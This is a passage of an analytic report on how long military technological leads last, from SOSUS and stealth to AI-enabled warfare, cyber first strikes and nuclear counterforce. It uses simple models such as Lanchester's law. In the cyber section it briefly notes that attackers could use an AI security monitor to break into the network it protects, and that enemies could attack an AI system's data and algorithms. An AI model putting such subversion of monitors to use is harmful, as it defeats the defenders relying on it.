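| Battlefield nuclear weapons | 1952–53 | None | 1954, Soviet training for nuclear battlefields | 1954, Soviet bomb for light aircraft |
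| Stealth aircraft | 1983, F-117 | 1991, Iraq | 1999, Serbia shot one down | 2017, China's J-20 |
| Guided bombs | 1968, laser-guided | 1972, Vietnam | 1999, Serbian decoys | Late 1970s, Soviet laser-guided bombs |
| Satellite navigation | 1978, first GPS satellite | 1991, Iraq | 2003, Iraqi jammers | 1995, Russia's GLONASS, or 2020, China's BeiDou |
| Submarine tracking | 1954, seabed listening stations | None, but important in the 1962 Cuban crisis | About 1973, longer-range Soviet missiles | No equal network, but near parity in quietness by the 1980s |

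Several of these dates depend on definitions. A German guided bomb sank the Italian battleship Roma in 1943, so 1968 marks only the start of laser-guided bombs. F-117s dropped their first bombs in Panama in 1989, but only two. The US Navy had an earlier satellite navigation system, Transit, by 1964, and GPS was not complete until 1995.

The dates for counters are even more debatable. A Serbian missile crew used an old long-wavelength radar and good tactics to shoot down an F-117, but it was the only one NATO lost in the war. Iraq's jammers did little to stop American bombs in 2003, and American aircraft destroyed some of the jammers. Satellite-guided weapons ran into serious trouble only twenty years later, in Ukraine.

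The J-20 is the most disputed rival system. POGO's *China Threat Inflation and America’s Nonsensical Plans* (2022) calls it roughly equivalent to the F-22 and F-35, whereas Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior. If the lead in stealth ended in 2017, it lasted 34 years. Russia's satellite system was complete by about the end of 1995 but had only a handful of working satellites by 2001.

The date a rival fields a weapon may reveal little about how long an advantage lasts. The Soviet Union had its own laser-guided bombs within about ten years, but it lacked the sensors, trained crews and stocks to use them as the United States did in 1991. The American lead in using guided bombs therefore lasted far longer than the lead in the bombs themselves.

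### Tracking Soviet submarines

The best example of a long and mostly secret lead is SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that the US Navy began laying in lines on the seabed in the 1950s. The microphones listened to a layer of the deep ocean that traps low-frequency sound and can carry it for thousands of miles. A submarine's pumps and turbines hum at steady pitches, which analysts could pick out from the noise of the sea. The Navy could then send an aircraft or a submarine to search the area more closely.

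Early Soviet nuclear submarines were loud, and their commanders often did not know that anyone was following them. In 1969 the American submarine Lapon trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American anti-submarine warfare and the next decade a period of "acoustic parity".

A simple calculation explains why quieter submarines could end this lead. If sound spreads equally in all directions, making a submarine L decibels quieter divides the range at which a given microphone hears it by

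10^(L/20)

A reduction of 20 decibels therefore shortens a range of 100 kilometres to 10. In the deep layer, where sound spreads mostly sideways, the same reduction can divide the range by 100. Real oceans are more complicated, but the calculation shows how much range a network built to detect loud machines could lose if those machines became quieter.

The Soviet navy first had to understand how exposed it was. The National Interest's *Victor III* says John Walker, an American navy communications specialist in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered his services. He and his spy ring sold secrets for nearly two decades. An article on the Submarine Force Museum website says he could reveal details of SOSUS and American submarine operations, and that the Soviets changed their naval war plans partly as a result.

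The Soviets responded in two ways. From about 1973, their new submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, so the submarines no longer had to pass the listening stations. This bypassed the network before Soviet engineers had solved the problem of submarine noise. In the late 1970s, the Soviets introduced the much quieter Victor III submarine.

Walker's contribution to the quieting is hard to judge. The Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, a review of Cote's study, calls both his spying and the sale of Toshiba milling machines "major blows". But the machines reached the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, after the first Victor III was at sea, so they can only have helped later submarines. Walker could tell Soviet engineers that noise was giving their submarines away, but they still had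 to redesign the machinery, which seems to have taken about ten years.

In the window model, Soviet T(notice) was therefore more than a decade. Hiding how well a capability works delays every response to it, not only copying. The US Navy could hide how well its tracking worked because it was following Soviet submarines without sinking them, whereas in a war the losses would have alerted the Soviet Union.

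### China's missiles against bases, ships and satellites

Chinese officers studied the Gulf War closely, but their government did not immediately build forces to fight the United States. Henley (2021) told a US congressional commission that serious planning for a war with America over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, began after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. According to *The 21st Century's Great Military Rivalry* (Allison and Glick-Unterman, 2022), China's weapons for keeping American forces away were still little more than a planning idea in 2000.

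China responded by preparing to attack the bases that American aircraft depend on. A stealth fighter is hard to find in the air, but stealth doesn't protect it when it is parked at a base whose location is known. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) cites Pentagon figures of 550 intermediate-range and 1,300 medium-range Chinese ballistic missiles that can reach targets across the region. China can also protect its own aircraft from this kind of attack. The paper counts more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters that China has built over roughly the past decade, compared with 22 that the US Air Force has built at its bases in the region.

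Ships are harder to hit than fixed targets because they move. China developed the DF-21D, a ballistic missile with a range of nearly 1,000 miles, to attack aircraft carriers. A carrier sailing at 30 knots travels about 9 kilometres in ten minutes, so information about its position soon goes out of date. China needs satellites, radars or aircraft to find and track the ship, and the missile must then locate the ship near the end of the flight. The US Navy can jam the sensors, use decoys or shoot at the missile. Nobody knows how well all this would work, since China has never used it in a war.

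American battle networks also depend on satellites. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile at a height of about 850 kilometres. GPS satellites orbit far higher, at around 20,000 kilometres, but many imaging satellites fly low enough to be vulnerable.

The American lead from the 1970s had clearly narrowed by about 2010, when China's DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile was entering service. Fear of Chinese and Russian missiles was one of the main reasons the Pentagon launched the Third Offset in 2014.

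### Did the earlier leads last for decades?

CNAS (2019) claims that American technology gave the United States "decisive conventional overmatch" against regional opponents for more than twenty years after the Cold War, and that the Soviet Union could never match that technology. The dates support the first claim, since from the Gulf War until at least the early 2010s the United States could destroy a regional power's air defences and main army with few losses. The second claim is too broad, because the Soviet Union copied battlefield nuclear weapons within about two years and eventually built submarines nearly as quiet as American ones.

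The best evidence on whether these leads helped to win the Cold War comes from the Soviet side. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, warned publicly that accurate conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled that Ogarkov had told him the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and had wondered whether that was possible without a political one. If other Soviet leaders thought the same, American technology strengthened the case for reform.

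The American leads probably helped win the Cold War, but we cannot separate their effect from everything else that happened in the 1980s. The Soviet economy had serious problems unrelated to guided bombs, and the price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev also refused to use the army to keep Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, which is largely why it ended there, and American military technology did not force him to make that decision.

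Offset advantages can last for years after rivals start investing to counter them. China needed about a decade after 1999 to field a missile for attacking carriers, and longer to build enough weapons to threaten most American bases in the region, even during one of the fastest economic expansions in history.

The American lead after 1991 lasted twenty years partly because no rival could afford a serious response for much of the 1990s. Russia's economy had collapsed and China was still poor. The length of that lead is therefore poor evidence for how long a similar one would last against China today.

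### Robotics and AI from 2014

Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, was the main advocate of the Third Offset. Earlier offsets had been meant to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces, while the Third was a response to China and Russia's accurate long-range missiles and strong air defences, which could keep American forces from reaching a war at all. Work hoped that AI, autonomous vehicles and closer cooperation between people and machines would restore the American advantage. Gentile and colleagues found that officials disagreed about which technologies mattered, and that even Work sometimes left the choice open, as long as the technology came with a new way of fighting.

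They suggest judging the plan by whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, influenced American defence strategy, or brought the Pentagon and technology companies closer together. They judge that it succeeded on strategy and on cooperation with companies, but that it was too early to say whether it had offset Chinese and Russian capabilities.

According to CNA, an American research organisation, the Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind the earlier offsets, while commercial companies were developing nearly all of what the Third Offset needed. A Chinese company can study American AI models and buy much of the same equipment, whereas the Soviet Union could not buy stealth aircraft from Lockheed. Hasik (2018) already doubted in *Beyond the Third Offset* that autonomy and AI would be lasting American strengths.

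Rivals therefore needed no special counter to the Third Offset. China was investing in the same technologies and already dominated the market for small drones. In *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre (2026) concludes that the United States and China are now essentially equal in AI technology, but he thinks the United States is behind in drones. He contrasts Ukraine's output of four million drones a year with the 50,000 that the US Army is acquiring, though the Pentagon plans to produce 340,000 by 2027.

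The Third Offset has not restored a broad American advantage over China, but it may have produced a lead in one narrow use of AI. The best evidence for this is Project Maven, which Work set up in 2017. Iran had nothing to match it in the 2026 war, which Scharre thinks was probably the first with significant use of large language models in combat. The Third Offset was aimed at China, however, and there is little public evidence of how Maven compares with whatever China's armed forces use.

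Proposals for a further offset have followed. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) argues that defence institutions adapt slowly and still invest too much in existing weapons, a complaint Work also made.

### Scharre and Blair on the American lead

Scharre argues that the Third Offset failed, and that the United States has no discernible advantage in the technologies now changing warfare and will not be able to gain one. He expects commercial AI to keep spreading, but would still restrict chip exports and crack down on distillation, because extending a lead from three months to 18 would give American forces more time to learn how to use the technology. Like Jeffrey Ding, he thinks adopting a tool first matters more than inventing it.

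His case is strong for commercial models and cheap drones but weaker for complete military systems, which take much longer to copy than models. His claim that the United States will not be able to regain a lead is a forecast, and he gives more evidence about the present than about the future.

In the same issue of Foreign Affairs as Scharre's essay, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific from 1999 to 2002, took a much more confident view of the balance with China. He argues that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. According to *Ce s-ar întâmpla dacă China ar ataca Taiwanul*, Digi24's summary of Blair's essay, he thinks military technology now favours Taiwan and the United States. China spread its money among aircraft carriers, space systems and nuclear weapons, so it lacks the landing ships for an invasion, and its long-range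 anti-ship missiles do not belong to its navy.

Blair accepts that defending against those missiles costs the United States much more than building them costs China, but he thinks American countermeasures can make many of them ineffective. Domino Theory, a news site covering Taiwan, quotes him as writing that China was "consistently thwarted" in trying to take the island in Pentagon war games that used both sides' secret systems. Outsiders cannot check those games, and some took place up to ten years ago, when China had fewer missiles. Blair also points to the Iran war, in which American carrier groups suffered no significant hits, according to Infobae's *Los límites del poder militar de China* (2026).

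Shugart, a retired submarine officer, answers that Iran's missiles and sensors are far less capable than China's. He adds that China has spent years adapting civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, so counting only its naval landing ships misses much of what it could send across the strait. Blair cites new American hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre, as a reason for confidence. Shugart says China already has about 600 hypersonic weapons in service, while the United States has only begun to field a few.

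Shugart also doubts that Taiwan could rely on drones for its defence. Taiwan's president has proposed making about 200,000 over five years. Ukraine plans to build 7 million in 2026, or about 200,000 every ten days. Ukraine can also import parts across land borders, while China would try to cut Taiwan off.

Other specialists also disagree. The Belfer Center (2021) warned that the United States would probably lose a limited war over Taiwan unless it chose to widen the conflict. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?*, Michael O'Hanlon says China is "not even close to parity" overall, while Bruce Jones thinks it has eroded the American technological lead in most kinds of warfare above the water. John Culver expects China to have the advantage if the outcome depends on which side runs out of munitions first.

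Blair and Scharre disagree less than their titles suggest, because Scharre asks whether the United States still leads in new technology and Blair asks whether China can take Taiwan. Missiles and drones that make it dangerous for American ships to approach China also make it dangerous for Chinese ships to cross to the island. The United States could therefore have lost the freedom it had in 1991 without China gaining the ability to invade. Blair's stronger claim, that technology is now moving in America's favour, is hard to reconcile with Shugart's figures.

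All three Brookings contributors agree that the United States is still ahead in undersea warfare. American submarines could attack an invasion fleet even if Chinese missiles had closed the nearby airfields. Culver warns that this lead could shrink quickly. Almost half of the navy's roughly 50 attack submarines are from an ageing class that it will soon retire, and American shipyards are building replacements slowly. He also expects China's newest submarines, now under construction, to be nearly as quiet as American ones.

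## Whether AI's speed can outrun countermeasures

Most military leads end because rivals have time to respond. AI might be an exception if it can act, or design new weapons, so fast that the conflict is over before any response is ready. In the window model, T(scale) and T(settle) would then total less than the time the quickest counter, copy or bypass takes.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University, makes a bold version of this claim. It predicts that an AI with more than human ability will arrive within about a decade and treats it as a weapon that exceeds nuclear precedents. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026), who work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI for military planning, make a more modest claim about such systems. They compare a commander who has one to a chess player who makes three moves for each of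 the opponent's. But a chess move takes effect at once, while an order to an armoured division may take days to carry out.

### Decisions, development and deployment

AI can speed up decisions, the development of weapons, or their deployment. In each case, some other step then limits the pace.

| What AI speeds up | Work it can shorten | Slowest step that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Analysing data and drawing up plans | Moving forces, and often a commander's approval |
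| Weapon development | Design and programming | Experiments and tests |
| Deployment | Sending software to equipment already in service | Making new hardware and training units |

Planning has plenty of room for improvement. Tadross and Jonker write that American operational plans take two years to produce and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from.

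But faster planning does not make an aircraft fly faster. Suppose a strike takes ten hours, with six for analysis and approval and four for the flight. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, the strike takes

4 + 6 ÷ 100 = 4.06 hours

The whole operation is then only about 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The United States faced a similar limit in Iran, where Maven could process targets much faster than American forces could strike them. Decision speed matters more in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react, and in cyber attacks, where nothing has to be physically moved.

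The same limit applies to research. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, argues that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Simulations can replace some experiments, but a simulated battle is only as good as its assumptions about the enemy, and designers know least about the enemy's next countermeasure. A government could skip tests to save time, but it would risk fielding a weapon that fails. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the Pentagon modernise its testing and oversight but not eliminate them.

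Deployment can be very fast if the hardware already exists. An army with 50,000 drones in storage could install better targeting software on all of them in a few days. A rival might have counted the drones years earlier without knowing what the new software would let them do. A new aircraft or satellite gives more warning because it takes time to build.

### How numbers can make up for effectiveness

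If AI makes each weapon much more effective, a rival may still be able to match it with more weapons. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a way to calculate how many during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and let a and b be the rate at which each unit destroys enemy units. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. Each side's strength is therefore

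strength = effectiveness × numbers²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 100 drones are each four times as effective as the enemy's, their strength is 4 × 100² = 40,000. The enemy can match that with 200 ordinary drones, since 200² is also 40,000. With 250, the enemy would win and have 150 left.

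*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), applies the square law to aircraft. Its example, as reported in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, is the Me 262, a German jet fighter that was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 in 1945. By the square law, three times as many P-51s would cancel that advantage. The RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

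Cheap robotic aircraft could make such numbers affordable. The study estimates that China's J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as one would. An air force could buy 4.7 times as many for the same money, and each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective to match them, because 4.7² ≈ 22. The law helps the side that is behind in AI only if it can produce more than the leader, which can buy cheap weapons too. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap weapons could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces.

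### Where the square law fails

Lanchester's calculation assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switch to a new target as soon as it destroys one. It also assumes that effectiveness stays constant, no reinforcements arrive, and nobody retreats.

If soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit. Strength is then effectiveness multiplied by numbers, so a side needs four times as many weapons to match an enemy's fourfold gain in effectiveness. The same is roughly true if the ground is too narrow for everyone to fight at once. The side that leads in AI would therefore prefer a battle in which the enemy cannot use all its forces at once.

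Air combat may not follow the square law either. In the RAF's *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the law against data from several air campaigns and found that it did not fit. The data showed a difference between attack and defence that Lanchester's symmetrical equations leave out. This weakens the RAND example, since the number of P-51s needed to beat the jets may have depended heavily on which side was attacking. American pilots also got around the Me 262's speed by attacking it as it took off or landed.

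History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* predicts that numbers will matter most in future air campaigns, followed by persistence and then technical quality. Evidence from past campaigns does not justify that much confidence in this ranking.

Missile battles need a different model because they can end in one exchange. U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In a simple form,

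ships lost = (missiles fired accurately − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

If ten ships fire six accurate missiles each and ten defenders shoot down four each, 20 missiles get through. If two hits disable a ship, the whole defending fleet is out of action, and any ship that has not yet fired never will. A few minutes' advantage in finding the enemy could therefore decide the battle, which is good evidence for the speed argument. But if each defender could shoot down five missiles instead of four, only five ships would be lost. A fleet can install better defences years before the battle, and this doesn't require it to make decisions faster than the enemy.

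### RAND's four competitions

Burdette and his co-authors break warfare down into four competitions and consider how AI might change each one. They draw on military history, cost estimates and theory, and call the result a preliminary assessment. Homeland Security News Wire, which reprinted the main findings under the study's own title, reports that they expect the following:

- **Quantity against quality:** Quantity could gain a significant edge as uncrewed systems become cheaper and more capable, though expensive weapons will still have important uses.
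- **Hiding against finding:** AI will improve finding, but better deception could keep the contest open.
- **Central against local command:** A mixture of the two, called mission command, will remain desirable.
- **Cyber offence against cyber defence:** AI could make military networks more resilient in the long term, though attackers will still get into some of them.

The finding on deception is the most directly relevant to speed. AI lets one side combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals much faster than people could. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team imagines the other side using AI to coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move its troops when no satellite is overhead. The first side would then have a lot of misleading data to analyse. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that American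 officials have similar worries about their own operations.

The study's better argument for hiding is that no AI can analyse information that its sensors never collected. Its other argument is that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker because a targeting system could find answers that are good enough, as airlines do every day with NP-hard scheduling problems.

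Information also explains the finding on command. Under mission command, senior officers set the goal and local units decide how to reach it. Even with a brilliant AI, a headquarters doesn't know everything its forward units can see, especially if the enemy is jamming their radios. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, thinks general AI could make war move faster than human thought, which would make the instructions a commander gives before the fighting even more important.

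The cyber finding leaves open what happens in the near future. AI could help programmers remove flaws before they release software, which would help defenders most. But armed forces will keep using older software for many years, and attackers can already use AI to search it for flaws. They could also use an AI security monitor to get into the network it protects.

Burdette and his co-authors advise Washington not to count on an unassailable first-mover advantage. Their evidence that a capable enemy has several possible responses is stronger than their evidence of how soon any of them would work.

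### Weisiger on the limits of a perfect intelligence

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a broader argument in a November 2025 essay. He expects that even an AI that makes better and faster decisions than any general would struggle against a capable army.

His argument about better decisions relies on the enemy being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can go north or south and the defender has reserves to cover only one route. An attack succeeds 80 percent of the time where there are no reserves and 20 percent where there are. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to put the reserves, even a perfect strategist on the attacking side wins only half the time.

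This protects the defender from an attacker that is cleverer, but not from one that is better informed. If the attacker's sensors locate the reserves correctly 90 percent of the time, its chance of success rises to

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent

The AI would still have only about a 30 percent chance of winning four such battles in a row, compared with 6 percent for an attacker that had to guess. The value of a brilliant military AI therefore depends heavily on whether the defender can hide.

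Weisiger also points out that AI-controlled forces would need constant replacements, because weapons do not survive long in a battle between equal opponents. If a stock of drones is running down, it lasts

days = stock ÷ (daily use − daily production)

An army that has 30,000 drones, uses 3,000 a day and makes 1,000 a day can sustain that rate for 15 days. If AI lets it find enough targets to use 6,000 a day, it runs out in six days. It may do the same damage sooner, but if the enemy is still fighting after that, the army can use only the 1,000 drones a day that its factories make.

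Weisiger concedes that swarms moving at superhuman speed might overwhelm a well-prepared local defence. He expects defenders to respond with jamming and simple nets, as they have in Ukraine. He also thinks AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. An AI system might have blind spots, since current models solve difficult problems but make basic mistakes. An enemy could look for those mistakes, and the AI leader would be most exposed when it first used the system.

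An enemy can also try to defeat a fast system by interfering with what it runs on. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes how an enemy could attack the system's data, algorithms or computing power with hacking, physical strikes or electromagnetic weapons. The study is based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so it cannot show how often such attacks would succeed. An enemy can prepare many of these attacks in peacetime, and RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that they could make a crisis less stable.

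Weisiger limits his argument to wars between advanced armed forces, and it is sound for those wars. He thinks AI would widen the gap between modern militaries and those unprepared to fight them. A weak state might therefore lose its army before it could adapt, as Iraq did in 2003.

### A disarming cyber attack

These limits matter less if one attack can settle the conflict. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) uses "wonder weapon" to mean a capability that suddenly gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy completely unable to strike back with cyber weapons.

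Even this would leave the enemy's tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons in place. To win a war, the attacker would have to disable many of these weapons too, or attack with its own forces before the enemy restored its computers. Mitre himself told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

Past cyber attacks have achieved much less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons: attackers could not confidently predict the effects, complex secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That could make large attacks much more common, but a government planning to disarm a nuclear power in a single attack would care most about being able to predict the effects.

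Small uncertainties add up when an attack has to succeed everywhere. If the enemy has 100 separate systems and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent

This assumes that the systems fail independently. If they run the same software, one flaw might disable them all, and the attacker's chances would be much better. A defender can reduce that risk by running different software on its most important systems and keeping some of them off outside networks.

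The evidence from 2026 shows real progress in cyberattacks, but nothing close to a disarming strike. Unlike the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, a military network has people watching it, and some of its equipment may be unlike anything in the public code that models are trained on. But models can now turn published fixes into working attacks, so armed forces that install updates slowly are at more risk than before.

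Defenders have also had some success with AI. They have used Mythos Preview to find flaws, and Hugging Face used AI to respond to the July break-in. Neither case shows whether AI could protect a country's military networks from a single attack that an enemy had prepared for years.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A nuclear counterforce strike is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. If it worked, the attacker could threaten the enemy without fear of retaliation. Weapons on submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest to destroy because the attacker first has to find them.

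Pimpale argues that AI might make this possible by the mid-2030s by speeding up military research and cutting the cost of surveillance satellites, accurate weapons and missile defences. The essay covers only whether the technology could work and leaves out most of the politics. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI, and calls present missile defences grossly inadequate for the task.

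An attacker could fail by missing very little. Suppose only six enemy warheads survive and its defences have an 80 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74 percent

To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all six warheads, the defences would need to stop each one more than 99 percent of the time. The attacker could not test the whole plan in advance, and the other side would need only one warhead to destroy a city.

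Two to five years would also give a rival time to respond if it noticed the satellites and interceptors going up. It could put more of its weapons on alert, build decoys or add missiles, and some of those steps take much less than two years. Pimpale replies that the state with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That might be true of research, but the attacker would also have to build and deploy each answer, and its attack would have to succeed almost completely.

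A faster route might be a program that found submarines in data from existing sensors, since it would need no large construction project that the rival could see. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines was an early example of such a secret lead. Pimpale notes that many Americans in the 1980s thought the United States was again close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The United States did not try, and the Soviet Union did not submit. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win a state its everyday disputes, and the American experience from 1945 to 1949 supports him.

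### Secrecy before first use

In Ukraine, the opposing side usually starts work on a countermeasure after it has seen a weapon in action, recovered the wreckage or lost a few vehicles. A weapon kept secret until one decisive attack would give a rival none of this evidence beforehand. T(notice) might then be longer than the whole war, in which case the rival's skill at building countermeasures would not help.

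Secrecy also limits the attacker, which can't practise on the real target without risking discovery and so won't know whether its AI has the kind of blind spot Weisiger describes. A disarming attack has to work the first time, whereas HIMARS crews could learn from hundreds of strikes. Cyber attackers can test more easily because they can buy many of the programs their enemies use and try attacks on their own copies.

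A government also cannot easily threaten a rival with a weapon it is hiding. To be believed, it has to show that the weapon works, and the rival can then start on a counter. Pimpale argues that an open nuclear build-up might persuade the weaker state to give in without a war, but that a secret one is less likely to provoke countermeasures. A state that wants to get its way without fighting therefore has to hope that the rival gives in before it adapts.

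The best reason to think AI might be an exception is that an advantage could be prepared in secret. The danger is greatest where the hardware already exists, a software change could make it much more powerful, and a single success would be decisive. Better drone-guidance software meets the first two conditions but rarely the third, because an army can lose many vehicles and keep fighting.

### When rivals have AI too

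A rival can use AI to analyse an unfamiliar signal, design a decoy or repair a flaw in its software. The rival's models can save it time even if they are not the best in the world.

In the earlier example of a targeting program, the leader needed five months to equip its army and three to force a settlement, while the rival needed two months to notice and four to build decoys. If AI halves the time the leader takes to equip its army but does not make the enemy's government give in any sooner, the leader needs 5.5 months in total. This is slightly less than the rival's six, so the lead could be decisive. But if the rival's own AI halves the time it takes to build decoys, the rival needs only four months and the leader is again too late.

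AI's speed is unlikely to shorten negotiations much, because a government may hold out for years after its army has lost the advantage. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee any military benefit without a "theory of victory", a plan for turning better AI into a worthwhile result.

The rival's response is also limited by the steps its AI cannot speed up, as Amdahl's law describes. The AI may design a better jammer in an afternoon, but the rival still has to manufacture 10,000 of them. AI will therefore probably speed up software fixes and new tactics before it speeds up new hardware. A state that depends on AI for its defence also needs to keep some of that AI running where an enemy's first cyber attack cannot reach it.

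## Whether an AI lead can reinforce itself

If AI speeds up the leader and the follower equally, the gap between them does not have to grow. A lead lasts only if being ahead helps the leader advance faster than its rivals can learn from it. AI could help in this way by speeding up research on the next AI, collecting data that improve it, earning money for more computing power, or helping its owner hold rivals back. Narrow weapon systems have only some of these advantages.

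| How a lead could feed itself | Narrow weapon system | AI research tool or general model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | No, since a program that finds tanks cannot design a better program | Yes |
| Data from use | Yes, but mostly in wartime | Yes, from every customer |
| Revenue and computing power | Little, apart from export orders and larger budgets | Yes |
| Hindering rivals | Mostly in wartime, though a cyber tool can do it at any time | Yes, usually through the government behind it |

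Cyber weapons are a borderline case. The best cyber models are general models that are good at writing code, a skill that also helps with AI research. A lead in cyber attack may therefore reinforce itself by speeding up AI research in a way that a lead in drone guidance does not.

### What a weapon learns from combat

The most obvious way for a weapon system to reinforce its own lead is by collecting data. A drone that films an attack also films the enemy's newest decoys, and engineers can use the footage to retrain the drone's software.

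But more data usually bring smaller and smaller improvements. Suppose a program's error rate halves whenever its makers collect four times as much footage. The leader has four times as much footage as the follower, and their error rates are 10 and 20 percent. If both then increase their footage sixteenfold, their error rates fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. The leader still has four times as much footage, but its lead in accuracy has fallen from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

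Old footage also becomes less useful as the enemy changes its camouflage. And both armies in a war collect data, as Russia and Ukraine have for years.

Footage from one war may not suit the next war. For example, the data American forces collected on Iranian targets in 2026 would be less useful against China.

### A small model of feedback and leaks

A small model, devised for this report, compares how fast a lead feeds itself with how fast it leaks away:

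dx/dt = (k − s)x

Here x is the gap in ability between leader and follower, k is the rate at which the lead reinforces itself, and s is the rate at which knowledge leaks to the follower. The gap grows if k is larger than s and shrinks if k is smaller. After t years, the gap is its starting size multiplied by e^((k − s)t).

Suppose rivals close the gap at a rate s of 1.5 a year, while the lead reinforces itself at a rate k. With k = 0.5, the gap halves in about 8 months, instead of about five and a half without feedback. With k = 2, it doubles in about 17 months. These rates are invented, but they show that positive feedback can slow a lead's decline without making the lead permanent.

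Secrecy can matter as much as faster research. If the leader in the first case cut s from 1.5 to 0.25, the gap would double in a little under three years, even with the leader's weak feedback.

The model leaves out counters and bypasses because x measures ability, not military effect. A narrow tool can also improve only so much. A program that already identifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points, so a follower can come close even if it never catches up.

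### How weak feedbacks can combine

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, builds a fuller model of two economies competing in general AI. It follows the gap in the quality of their AI, the gap in how widely they use it, and the gap in their computing hardware. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful, investment responds quickly and any initial head start has worn off. With simpler letters than the original, the model is then

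dx/dt = ax + bz and dz/dt = cx + dz

where x is now the gap in quality and z the gap in use. The numbers a and d are negative if each gap would close by itself. The number b measures how much wider use improves the AI, and c measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Both gaps close if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc.

Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that ad = 0.25. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.9, then bc is 0.18 and the gaps eventually halve about every nine years. If b rises to 0.4, bc is 0.36 and they eventually double about every seven years. Learning more from using AI is enough to turn the leader's shrinking lead into a growing one, even though the leader has become no better at using AI to improve AI.

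This is why Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance. A chip shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which limits what it learns. But if the leader's extra income lets it add chips faster than its rivals, the shortage protects its lead.

In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads faded and others grew into extreme dominance. The follower did much better if it responded while the gap was small. It could often delay or avoid dominance that came from data and investment, but could do little once AI was rapidly improving AI.

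The simulations show that lasting dominance is possible, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under control. He also keeps the catch-up rate constant. He notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

Little of this applies to a drone or a targeting program, because neither earns money for more hardware. The nearest equivalent is a weapon that sells abroad, as Turkey's TB2 drone did. Its maker can invest the money in better drones, but each sale also gives a foreign army a drone that others can study.

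### How much AI already speeds up AI research

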